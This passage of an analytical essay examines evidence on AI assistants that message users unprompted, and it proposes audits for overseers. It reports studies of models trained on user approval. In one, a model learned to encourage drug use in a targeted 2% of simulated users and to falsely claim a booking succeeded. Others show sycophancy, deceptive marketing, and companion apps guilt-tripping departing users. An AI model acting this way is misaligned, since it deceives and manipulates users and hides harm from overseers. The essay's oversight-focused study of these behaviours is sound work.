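The points are not independent, because they come from only 100 people. Differences in how organised people are matter little, since the trial compares each user's results when she gets a message with her own results when she doesn't. Uncertainty grows if the messages help some users and put others off. Suppose the effect varies between users with a standard deviation of 8 points. A different 100 people could then easily give a different result, which adds a second source of error of 8 / √100, or 0.8 points. Together the two sources give a standard error of about 1.04 points, so the gap is less than two standard errors and could plausibly be due to chance.

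Running the trial for 60 days instead of 30 would raise the gap to only 2.2 standard errors, while recruiting 200 people for 30 days would raise it to 2.7. A provider that reports millions of decision points should therefore also have to state how many people they came from.

A message can also affect what someone does after the assistant next decides whether to send one. If Ines reads a reminder at 11.00 and acts on it at 14.30, a trial with a two-hour window attributes her action to whatever the assistant did at 14.00, even if it did nothing. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed several micro-randomised trials and found that none had formally assessed this risk.

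Another error arises if the chance of sending varies. Suppose 30% of users act in the evening and 10% in the morning, whether or not they get a message. The assistant sends at 80% of 1,000 evening points and 20% of 1,000 morning points. Action then follows 26% of the messages and 14% of the silences, because most of the messages went out in the evening. The usual remedy is weighted and centred least squares, which *MRT for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains. It gives extra weight to the choice that was rarer at each kind of moment, so that evenings and mornings count equally among both the messages and the silences. This works only if the software recorded the probability of sending every time.

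Missing data can make a trial show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose the trial relies on users to report what they did, and 20% of them act whether or not they get a message. After a message, 90% of those who acted answer the question, but only 70% of those who didn't act do, perhaps because they feel embarrassed. When no message is sent, both groups answer equally often. Among the occasions with an answer, users acted on 24% of those with a message and 20% of those without. This false gap of four percentage points is twice the size of the gap in the example.

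Gaps in the data also grow as people tire of a study. *Effectiveness of gamified team competition as mHealth intervention for medical interns* reports a 26-week trial with 1,779 interns, in which so much data was missing by the end that the researchers analysed only the first 12 weeks. An agent has an advantage here because calendar entries and payments leave fewer gaps than questionnaires, but it needs permission to use them for this purpose.

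### What the main trials found

Four trials tested the effects of a single message or a week of messages. HeartSteps, whose results Klasnja's team published in 2019, sent sedentary adults suggestions to walk or to stand up and move, up to five times a day, at times they had chosen. *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?* (Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues, 2018) studied a workplace well-being app that sent health tips at most once a day. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial, part of the longer Intern Health Study, that randomised newly qualified American doctors each week to messages about mood, activity or sleep, or to no messages. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) tested an evening reminder from Drink Less, a British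 app for people who want to cut down on alcohol.

| Trial | People and length | Outcome | Effect | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps | 44 adults (37 analysed), 6 weeks | Steps in the next 30 minutes | 35 more, on an average of 253 (just short of statistical significance) | Yes, from 167 extra steps at the start |
| Bidargaddi and colleagues | 1,255 users, 89 days | Recording habits and feelings within 24 hours | 3.9% more likely | None detected |
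| NeCamp and colleagues | 1,565 interns, 26 weeks | Average mood, steps and sleep that week | Small, and dependent on the previous week | No strong evidence |
| Bell and colleagues | 349 users, 30 days | Opening the app within an hour | 3.5 times as likely | None detected |

In HeartSteps, suggestions to walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to stand up and move had no detectable effect. The second result may be partly because a step counter misses most of the benefit of standing up. Walking 59 steps takes less than a minute, so the gain matters only if it adds up over months, and the six-week study was too short to show whether it does.

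The 3.9% increase in Bidargaddi's trial is relative, so if half the users would have recorded their day anyway, a message raises that to about 52%. The researchers measured even this modest effect in a favourable group, because they had to leave out the 2,045 of the app's 3,300 users who did not have notifications enabled.

The intern trial is the most useful for anyone writing rules, because it shows that the same message can help at one time and harm at another. A week of sleep messages added about 8 minutes of sleep a night if an intern had averaged five hours a night the week before, but cut about 5 minutes if the intern had averaged eight. Mood followed a similar pattern, with messages raising the next week's average on a 10-point scale by 0.19 after a week at 3 but lowering it by 0.12 after a week at 9. Because most weeks were fairly good, the messages seem to have slightly lowered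 the interns' mood overall.

NeCamp and colleagues suggest sending mood messages only after weeks with mood scores below 7, and sleep messages only after weeks averaging under 6.9 hours of sleep. They want further trials to test these cut-offs, since a rule usually performs best on the data used to create it. A more flexible analysis suggested that after good weeks the sleep and activity messages may have no effect, rather than a harmful one. For Ines, the trial supports waiting for several short nights before suggesting an earlier bedtime, though the gain may be only a few minutes of sleep.

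### How quickly people stop responding

Habituation means that a message has less effect as it is repeated. In HeartSteps, suggestions to walk added 271 steps at the start, more than doubling the usual count, but the effect became much smaller as the weeks passed. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* reports a six-week trial with 93 students in which a text message at first added 729 steps a day, but this effect also shrank.

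The trials that detected no fading may still have missed it. Bell and colleagues estimated that the effect of the Drink Less reminder shrank by 0.7% a day, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 2.5% to a rise of 1.2%. The reminder initially made people 3.8 times as likely to open the app, and by day 30 that figure could have been anywhere from 1.8 to 5.4. The researchers had planned for 1,200 people in this part of the trial, largely to settle whether the effect faded, but they got only 350.

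The frequency and variety of messages may explain some of the difference between the trials' results. HeartSteps could send five suggestions a day. The interns got three or four messages in some weeks and none in others, and a given message repeated after sixteen weeks on average. Bidargaddi's app sent messages less and less often to people who had stopped using it, with gaps of up to fifteen days. But the trials also differed in who took part and what participants were asked to do, so none can prove that less frequent messages keep their effect.

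An average over the whole trial can hide habituation. In the example with 100 users, the 2-point gap might come from an effect that started at 4 points and fell steadily to zero by day 30. The provider could then truthfully report an average benefit even though its messages no longer helped. An overseer should ask for the effect in the most recent month among people who have had the assistant for at least six months.

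Habituation also misleads software that learns which message to send. Many such systems try several messages and increasingly choose whichever has worked best so far. Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, point out that these methods assume people's responses stay stable, which is rarely true when somebody is changing a habit. The software may therefore keep sending a tip that worked in September but that people now ignore. One remedy is to give recent responses more weight. The software also has to keep testing what happens when it sends nothing, or it can't detect when that works just as well.

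### Opening the app and living better

The largest effect in the table is on opening an app, which is also the easiest behavior for a notification to prompt. About 13% of Drink Less users opened the app in the hour after a reminder, compared with 4% when they got none. Over the following 24 hours the figures were 35% and 28%, so perhaps a quarter of the extra openings would have happened later anyway.

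The reminders did not clearly keep people using the app either. Bell and colleagues also gave some users a daily reminder and others none for the whole month. Half of those with reminders had stopped using the app by day 11, compared with day 7 for those without, but these groups were too small to rule out chance. The researchers could not tell whether the reminders reduced drinking, because users so often skipped entries in their drink diaries or filled them in days later that the diaries were unusable.

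*Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* tested notifications from an app meant to help people with high blood pressure walk more and eat less salt. The notifications made people use the app more but did not improve either behaviour in the short term. The intern messages did change behaviour a little, but had no visible effect on depression in the long run.

One reasonable argument for measuring app use is that a message might do nothing by itself but bring someone back to a programme that helps over several months. The blood pressure researchers think this may explain the longer-term improvements they saw. But the argument needs evidence that more use leads to better health. Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Weight Management Among Adults With Excess Body Weight*, found that people who engaged more with such programmes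 lost more weight. This doesn't establish that engagement caused the weight loss, because people who are losing weight have more reason to open a weight-loss app, and those who are gaining it may avoid the app.

The defence is weaker still for a commercial assistant, because the provider profits from use whether or not anyone benefits. The provider should count missed appointments and late bills, but it should also ask Ines whether she is glad to get the messages, since someone can pay every bill on time and still feel hounded.

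### What the reviews add

Reviewers combine trials because single ones can mislead, but in mental health there are still few to combine. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* (van Genugten, Thong and colleagues, 2025) found nine papers about five such interventions. People using one improved more than people without treatment, but no more than people who received another treatment. In the largest completed comparison, 55 people with bulimia had weekly therapy, and just over half also got a just-in-time adaptive intervention. Both groups improved about equally, but with so few people the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

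An older meta-analysis, which van Genugten and colleagues cite, reports much larger effects. In *Just-in-the-Moment Adaptive Interventions* (2020), Wang and Miller pooled 33 studies on problems such as smoking and excess weight. JITAIs beat waiting lists by 1.65 standard deviations and other treatments by 0.89, whereas most effects in the intern trial were between 0.05 and 0.15. Part of the gap exists because Wang and Miller looked at the final results of whole programmes, while NeCamp and colleagues looked at one week of notifications. But an average advantage of 0.89 over other treatments is so large that small samples and selective publication probably contributed to it.

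Newer reviews are more cautious. Yang and colleagues found 37 studies of JITAIs for physical activity, with 6,939 participants, but could pool step counts from only four randomised trials. The average gain was 534 steps a day, with a plausible range from a loss of 79 to a gain of 1,147. They judged only 3 of the 18 randomised trials to be at low risk of bias. Benefits looked larger where the comparison group got little or no help. In a Dutch trial, the JITAI group walked 202 fewer steps a day than a group with a plain step counter, though the difference could be due to chance. A provider should compare its assistant with a plain calendar alert before claiming that the assistant's adaptive features help.

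The evidence for young people is even weaker. *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations* (Guan, Amara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 interventions for people aged 10 to 25. Every study had at least one methodological weakness, and the studies differed too much to pool their results. *Positive changes in daily life?* pooled nine studies of phone exercises meant to make people happier, such as noting things to be grateful for. Across 2,619 people, the average gain in well-being was 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

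Research on nudges shows how much selective publication can matter. If a hundred teams test a useless message, two or three will find a significant benefit by luck, and a journal that prefers positive results will print mainly those. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data and found a corrected average of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The results varied widely, however, so some kinds of nudge may well work.

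DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided the problem in *RCTs to Scale* by obtaining all 126 trials, published or not, that two American "nudge units" had run for government agencies. The trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

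A gain of 1.4 percentage points is real, and worth having when a letter costs a few pence and the result is a vaccination. It also means that about 70 people get the nudge for each one who acts differently because of it. An overseer should expect effects of roughly this size from ordinary reminders, and ask for unusually good evidence from a provider that reports much larger ones. The provider should also register its trials in advance and publish them all, since it can select the results it likes, just as a journal can.

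### Messages that a language model writes

Almost all this evidence comes from messages that people wrote beforehand. Yang and colleagues searched for studies up to June 2026 and found only one in which a language model wrote the messages, the cardiac rehabilitation study mentioned earlier. No patient in that study received those messages.

Trials of chatbots mostly test conversations. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave half of 210 adults four weeks with a therapy chatbot called Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more in the chatbot group. The comparison covered everything the chatbot did, so it can't show whether anyone benefited from the chatbot contacting them first.

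A closer test is under way. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Cheng, Abraham and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of trials of Wysa, a mental health chatbot that partly uses language models, among people aged 45 and over with chronic pain. The chatbot follows fixed rules about when to write. After a day without contact, it sends a personalised message about a problem the person has mentioned. After a week, it says it will stop its notifications for three days unless the person objects. In every trial, one group gets none of these new messages.

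Cheng and colleagues will measure symptoms of anxiety and depression as well as use of the app, which are the right outcomes to measure. But the first trial has 58 people, so it can reliably detect only a large difference. Recruitment began in June 2025 and was due to end in 2026.

A company with a mass-market agent could learn more in a week. The invented assistant sends 26,000 messages a day. If the provider held back a random 10%, after seven days it could compare 18,200 withheld messages with 163,800 sent ones. With rates of 20% and 22%, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points, even allowing for differences between users. That is precise enough to test calendar messages and sleep tips separately, so a provider with this many users that has no evidence of benefit has chosen not to collect it.

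The provider could test whether the model's writing helps by making a second random choice, between sending the model's message and sending a plain sentence such as "Two appointments overlap on Thursday." If the plain sentence works as well, there is no reason to let the model personalise the wording and risk putting pressure on people. The provider would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or its instructions, because the old result would apply only to messages it no longer sends.

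### Asking people before experimenting on them

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. Kramer and colleagues published the results in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. Among people who saw fewer cheerful posts, the share of positive words in their own posts was about a tenth of a percentage point lower. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully met the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, had not reviewed it because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes.

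Bidargaddi and colleagues also relied on terms that users had accepted when they opened an account, although they analysed only anonymous data and the experiment only withheld some health tips. Bell and colleagues asked each person for consent, and 40% of those eligible did not agree. This was one reason their trial ended with 598 people instead of 2,000. People who agree may also be keener on the app than those who don't, so a trial limited to volunteers can overstate the benefit for everyone else.

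Some researchers think the public is too suspicious of such experiments. *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) found that people often accepted either of two untested policies for everyone but disapproved of assigning them at random to learn which was better. This preference is strange, since imposing an untested policy on everyone is also an experiment, but one that doesn't show whether the policy works. The argument applies well to sleep tips, because if the provider doesn't know whether they help, withholding one from Ines doesn't obviously wrong her.

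Some tests are not acceptable. An experiment that compares five ways of making Ines feel guilty, and keeps the one she finds hardest to ignore, would be a systematic search for her weak points. Providers should also never withhold fraud warnings or reminders that people have asked for, even for a test. Someone who has said "remind me of my tablets at eight" reasonably expects to hear from the assistant every time.

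Tests of ordinary unrequested messages should need only the sign-up notice and the "Leave the test" button described earlier. Tests that use health data or vary the emotional tone of messages need users' separate, explicit consent and approval from someone outside the product team. Users who refuse should get the normal service, as people who withdrew from the Drink Less trial did.

### Harms that a short trial misses

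A micro-randomised trial studies people who already have the assistant, and compares times when it sends a message with times when it doesn't. The trial can't detect a harm that is equally present at both times, and it can increasingly overstate the messages' benefit as people come to rely on them. Suppose people paid 90% of their bills on time before they had the assistant. A year later they pay 95% on time with a reminder, but only 70% when the trial withholds it, because they have stopped checking for themselves. The trial would show a gain of 25 points from the reminders, although the on-time rate with reminders is only 5 points higher than it was before people had the assistant.

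Some evidence suggests that people can lose skills in this way, though it comes from help they chose to use. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand Turkish school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres began using AI, the doctors found growths called adenomas in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may have contributed.

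Emotional dependence is harder to measure. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. A trial that randomly varied how often an agent wrote first could help separate cause from effect, if it lasted for months and researchers asked participants about their friends as well as the agent.

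The results can also miss annoyance. Users who are annoyed enough to switch notifications off produce no more decision points, so the remaining users are those who mind the messages least. A provider should keep the users who switched notifications off in its figures and report how many there are.

Detecting reliance requires comparing users with people who never got the messages, such as a holdout group. A provider could also ask volunteers who have had the assistant for a year to switch it off for two weeks. If they then missed more bills than they did before they joined, the reminders would have replaced their habit of keeping track of bills themselves. Many people would accept that, as they have accepted no longer knowing phone numbers by heart, but they would need to know about it before they cancelled their subscription or the provider withdrew the product.

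## Checking whose interests the messages serve

An overseer can seldom tell from a single message whether the assistant would have sent it, in the same words, if the provider earned nothing from it. When the provider's earnings do affect a message, the provider has rarely set out to cheat anyone. It may have trained the assistant on the wrong signal, told it to win back people who stopped using it, taken money from a shop, or let it keep asking for data.

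### Training on approval

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Meta trained a chatbot on its users' approval, using the heart emoji that people could attach to a reply from Meta AI. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with retention. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week, while the same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds.

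The team trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to that prediction. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell with both weights, and helpfulness fell further with the larger one. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model kept ending replies with "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often give a heart to close a conversation.

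An agent trained to get people to tap on its messages would learn to send whatever gets taps, and with some people that could do real harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to win the approval of simulated users, played by other models. Some of these users were tempted to take drugs and approved when the model encouraged them. Others wanted to book a flight when the booking tool had failed. The model soon learned to encourage the drug use and to say falsely that the flight was booked.

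In the most worrying version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Of the invented assistant's 20,000 users, 2% would be 400 people. An overseer who read every message to 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing all 400.

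The usual safeguards did not help much. After the training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored about the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data improved those scores but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. When another model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of the trip instead.

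These experiments used no real people, and the changes that Han and colleagues describe in a chatbot with real users are far milder. The difference has at least two explanations. Meta's training also rewarded helpfulness and safety, with helpfulness weighted more than twice as heavily as hearts, while Williams's model was mostly rewarded for approval alone. An average over a million prompts would also barely reveal a harm that affects one user in fifty. The two papers are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that an overseer should ask what else the training rewarded and look separately at the people who are easiest to influence.

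Later work supports the same conclusion. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% while disinformation nearly tripled, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so they don't show how common the deception was.

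Real users also reward some assistant behavior that is bad for them. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 leading models approved of what users had done 50% more than people did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. Users preferred the flattering models, and the paper argues that developers have little incentive to curb flattery because it drives engagement. That is slightly too pessimistic, since OpenAI has withdrawn updates that were too flattering (*Position*, 2026). But millions of people could notice that flattery and complain, whereas a guilt-inducing phrase that reaches only 400 users may never cause a complaint.

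### Messages that bring people back

In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for "Project Omni", in which Meta was training chatbots to message people first. The chatbots were characters that anyone could create with Meta's AI Studio, and the data-labelling company Alignerr was helping to train them. According to the guidelines, as quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project would provide value for users and ultimately improve "re-engagement and user retention". In one example, a film-loving character tells a user it hopes she is having "a harmonious day" and asks whether she has discovered any new soundtracks.

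SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) reports that the guidelines allowed a chatbot to write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages in the past 14 days. The chatbot could follow up only once, and had to stop if the person didn't answer. It also had to avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user had raised them. Human reviewers and an internal Meta tool checked the messages for quality.

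Meta confirmed the test. A spokesperson said that follow-ups let people explore topics of interest and have "more meaningful conversations", according to *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*, BusinessGhana's repost of a TechCrunch article. Meta declined to say how it planned to make money from the chatbots.

Stopping after one unanswered message is a good rule that an overseer could copy. But the guidelines select people by how much they have chatted, and the reported parts don't require them to need anything. A reviewer who checks only that a message is friendly and relevant would approve the question about soundtracks, even though it serves none of the user's goals.

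Muse has broader instructions of this kind. TIME found that they tell it to "strengthen your relationship" with the user by adapting how it talks and noticing inside jokes. In voice mode it must never call itself AI and must avoid references to lacking emotions or not being human. Shared jokes can make an assistant more pleasant to use, but that doesn't justify hiding what it is. A user who half forgets that she is talking to software may find it harder to ignore its messages or switch it off.

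The best evidence on how apps treat people who want to leave comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to software. In each of three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was over half among the longest, so an app can often tell when a user is about to leave.

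The team then held 200 conversations with each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used some form of emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The share was 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.ai, 31.0% for Replika, 57.0% for Talkie and 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none.

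Software sent what the paper's abstract calls "real farewells", so the audit doesn't show how often real users get such replies. It also doesn't show that anyone planned the replies. Some of the apps host characters that users write, and a character may be clingy because a user wrote it that way. Replika told WIRED in October 2025 that its companion lets people log off easily and even encourages breaks.

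De Freitas and colleagues tested the effects of such replies by having 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies, with the neutral one worded more plainly, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

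| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user | Further seconds in the chat | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
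| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper reports that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, a large multiple because people hardly ever continued after a neutral farewell. The most effective reply kept them for an extra 82 seconds. Some of the additional messages were polite or annoyed attempts to leave. In a sample of people who wrote again after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were going.

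The last column matters most for oversight. Hinting at one more thing to say kept people longest and didn't make them any more inclined to quit, though they did say they would leave an app that begged or grabbed. This counts against the argument, sometimes made by providers, that users will punish manipulation by leaving. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint made them more curious but didn't make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. It worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

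An agent that writes first could use the same trick by sending Ines "There's something in your inbox you'll want to see." A provider can prevent this by requiring every notification to state its subject. The neutral line shown on a locked screen should be the same for every message, so that it can't be used to pique her curiosity either.

### Advertisers, partners and requests for data

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use conversations with its AI in its advertising business. Fortune (2025) called this the first large-scale step towards making AI chats part of that business and noted that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said Meta AI would eventually earn money through ads or subscriptions. For now, Meta says it doesn't share Muse's data with its advertising system, according to TIME.

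That promise concerns data leaving the agent, but an advertiser can also influence what the agent suggests without receiving any data. If the shoe shop pays €6 for every pair sold, the assistant can use Ines's step count to pick the right evening to suggest shoes, without telling the shop anything about her. An overseer should therefore ask for two promises, one about where the data goes and one about whether payments can affect which messages the agent sends.

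Promises from partners need checking too. The ICO wants companies to have evidence about their suppliers' data sources, purposes and controls, rather than rely on labels or contracts alone. It adds that a company remains responsible for its advertising when an AI agent runs it. The assistant's provider may also lose control to companies it has no deal with. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* that outside service providers can steer proactive agents towards their own goals.

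Requests for data serve the provider less noticeably, because the user pays nothing at the time. Reports that Muse keeps asking for more data come from a September 2026 WIRED review. ClawBeat's summary of the review, *Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me* (2026), mentions constant prompts for more personal information and a memory that users can edit but not switch off completely. The summary doesn't say how many prompts there were, and one reviewer's experience can't show what most users see. Meta's general position, as it told TIME, is that each person decides how much access Muse gets.

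That answer would be more convincing if the agent asked for access only when it needed it for a task. If the agent says "I can't tell whether your insurer has paid without seeing your bank statements", Ines can decide whether the task is worth the access. She can't judge that from "Connect your bank so I can help you more", which doesn't mention a task. An overseer can count what share of requests name a task the user has under way, and how many repeat a request the user has already refused. A new assistant will naturally ask for more in its first weeks, so the fair comparison is between users who have had it for the same length of time.

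### How far a model can move people

An agent that serves its provider's interests does more damage if it is persuasive, and language models are persuasive on political questions. In the experiments on AI labels, a single argument or chat raised support by roughly 10 to 13 points out of 100. In Hackenburg's study, training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and prompting it well did so by up to 27%, while personalising its arguments added less than one point. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their statements less accurate.

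Salvi and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit from personal data in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and sometimes gave GPT-4 a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political leaning. With those facts, GPT-4's odds of increasing its opponent's agreement were 81% higher than a human debater's. Without them, its advantage was too small to rule out chance.

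The two results are closer than they look. The plausible range for the 81% figure is 26% to 161%, and a large change in odds can correspond to a small change on a 100-point scale. Salvi's participants also held structured debates, while Hackenburg's had freer conversations in which the model could persuade people with many factual claims. A model that can offer everyone so many facts may gain little from knowing who is reading.

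Neither experiment gave the model anything close to a year of someone's email, so they don't show how much an agent's memory adds to its persuasive power. Persuasion may also work differently in shopping than in politics. Wang and colleagues cite later work by Salvi's team showing that assistants told to promote products can influence which ones people choose. For now, an agent's persuasive power seems to come more from the provider's training and instructions than from the number of facts in its memory. But those facts still let an agent choose whom to approach and when, and a debate on a fixed topic can't measure the effect of that choice.

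### Whether more contact makes people lonelier

A provider that wants frequent contact could also harm its users if time with an agent replaces time with people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid participants to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants.

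Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped using AI for 14 days. This is a small difference, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The same group met more people in person, but its mood and general well-being did not measurably improve. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people answered that survey.

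The result is surprising because 84.4% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help when they didn't have it. If Ines's assistant has already told her which form to use, she saves five minutes but doesn't chat with the colleague she would have asked.

Two other randomised studies seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' result. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day for three weeks or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games were more habit-forming. But that trial added a new activity, whereas Zhao and colleagues removed one that had become part of people's routines. With about 90 people in each group, the trial probably also had too few participants to detect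 an effect as small as theirs.

The other study, a four-week one by Fang and colleagues, linked heavy daily use to loneliness. Zhao and colleagues found that how much people benefited from stopping depended on how long they had had an account, not on their daily minutes. Fang's team randomly assigned voice or text and the type of conversation, but not daily minutes, so the link with loneliness may not be causal. Everyone in Fang's study used the chatbot, so it can't show how they would have fared without it.

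An agent's manner may matter as much as the time people spend with it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user. A moderate setting produced the most engagement and attachment, while the highest put people off. Over time, people found the relationship-seeking AI less appealing, but they became more distressed at being separated from it and wanted more of its company in future. A provider that measures only use would see this growing attachment as success.

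None of these studies varied how often an agent messaged people first, so they don't show that unprompted messages make people lonely. But they give overseers good reason to doubt that frequent use means an agent is helping its users.

### Running the same case without the incentive

The most direct test for divided loyalty is to repeat a decision after removing what the provider stands to gain. Suppose an overseer selects 1,000 past occasions when the assistant could have suggested a purchase. The provider runs each one twice, with and without the commission it earns from a partner company. The assistant recommends the partner's product 310 times with the commission and 220 times without it. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 40, so the gap of 90 is strong evidence of divided loyalty.

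A drop in recommendations after the partnership is removed might have an innocent explanation. If the 20% discount disappeared too, the assistant would have been right to recommend the product less often. The two runs must therefore contain the same prices, stock and delivery times, and differ only in who gets paid. It also helps to repeat the test with the rival shop paying the commission instead. If the recommendations move to the rival, the quality of the product can't explain the change.

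Removing a commission from the assistant's instructions changes nothing if training has already taught it to favour sales, so the provider should then compare the assistant with a version trained without the reward. Meta made this comparison in its experiment with hearts, and Han and colleagues report that a training run took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. A large provider can afford that, so it has little excuse for saying it can't separate the effect of training.

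The same test can show whether the assistant targets susceptible people. The overseer gives Ines a lonelier or more trusting history and keeps everything else the same, including Thursday's clash. It counts against the provider if the lonelier Ines gets more shop offers, warmer invitations to chat or more pressure to reply. A different message alone doesn't prove exploitation, because the assistant may reasonably suggest that a lonely person ring a friend.

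### Comparing users who are about to leave with others

Many companies estimate which customers are likely to leave. The provider can use such an estimate, or a simpler sign such as six days without opening the app, to divide its users into those likely to leave and those likely to stay, then compare the messages the assistant sends to each group. If people who are likely to leave get more messages, or more emotional ones, the provider may be using the assistant to keep them.

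People who are likely to leave may get more messages because people who haven't opened the app have more unfinished business. Suppose 60% of likely leavers have a deadline coming up, compared with 30% of other users, and the assistant sends two messages a day to anyone with a deadline and one to anyone without. Likely leavers will then average 1.6 messages a day and everyone else 1.3, even though the assistant ignores who is likely to leave. The overseer should therefore compare people with similar deadlines, bills and appointments, and look for another explanation if likely leavers still get more messages.

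An experiment would give stronger evidence than matching. For a random half of the users who seem likely to leave, the provider could hide all signs of this from the assistant. If the other half then get more messages, or warmer ones, the assistant is reacting to the risk of losing them. The provider might say that it is reminding people of a service they value, and it could test that claim by sending one plain notice, such as "Your assistant is still on. You can pause or delete it here", and accepting whatever people do next.

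Wording needs a separate comparison because the tone of messages can change while their number stays the same. Readers who don't know which group a message came from can mark any that appeal to guilt, mention the assistant's feelings or don't say what they are about. Counting angry or needy phrases would miss the wording that De Freitas and colleagues found most effective, because it didn't sound hostile.

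### Asking a week later

People can open a message and still wish they hadn't received it. The provider should therefore show a sample of users a message they received the week before and ask, "Are you glad the assistant sent you this?" If it asked this question about 500 messages a day, a user would get it roughly once every 40 days.

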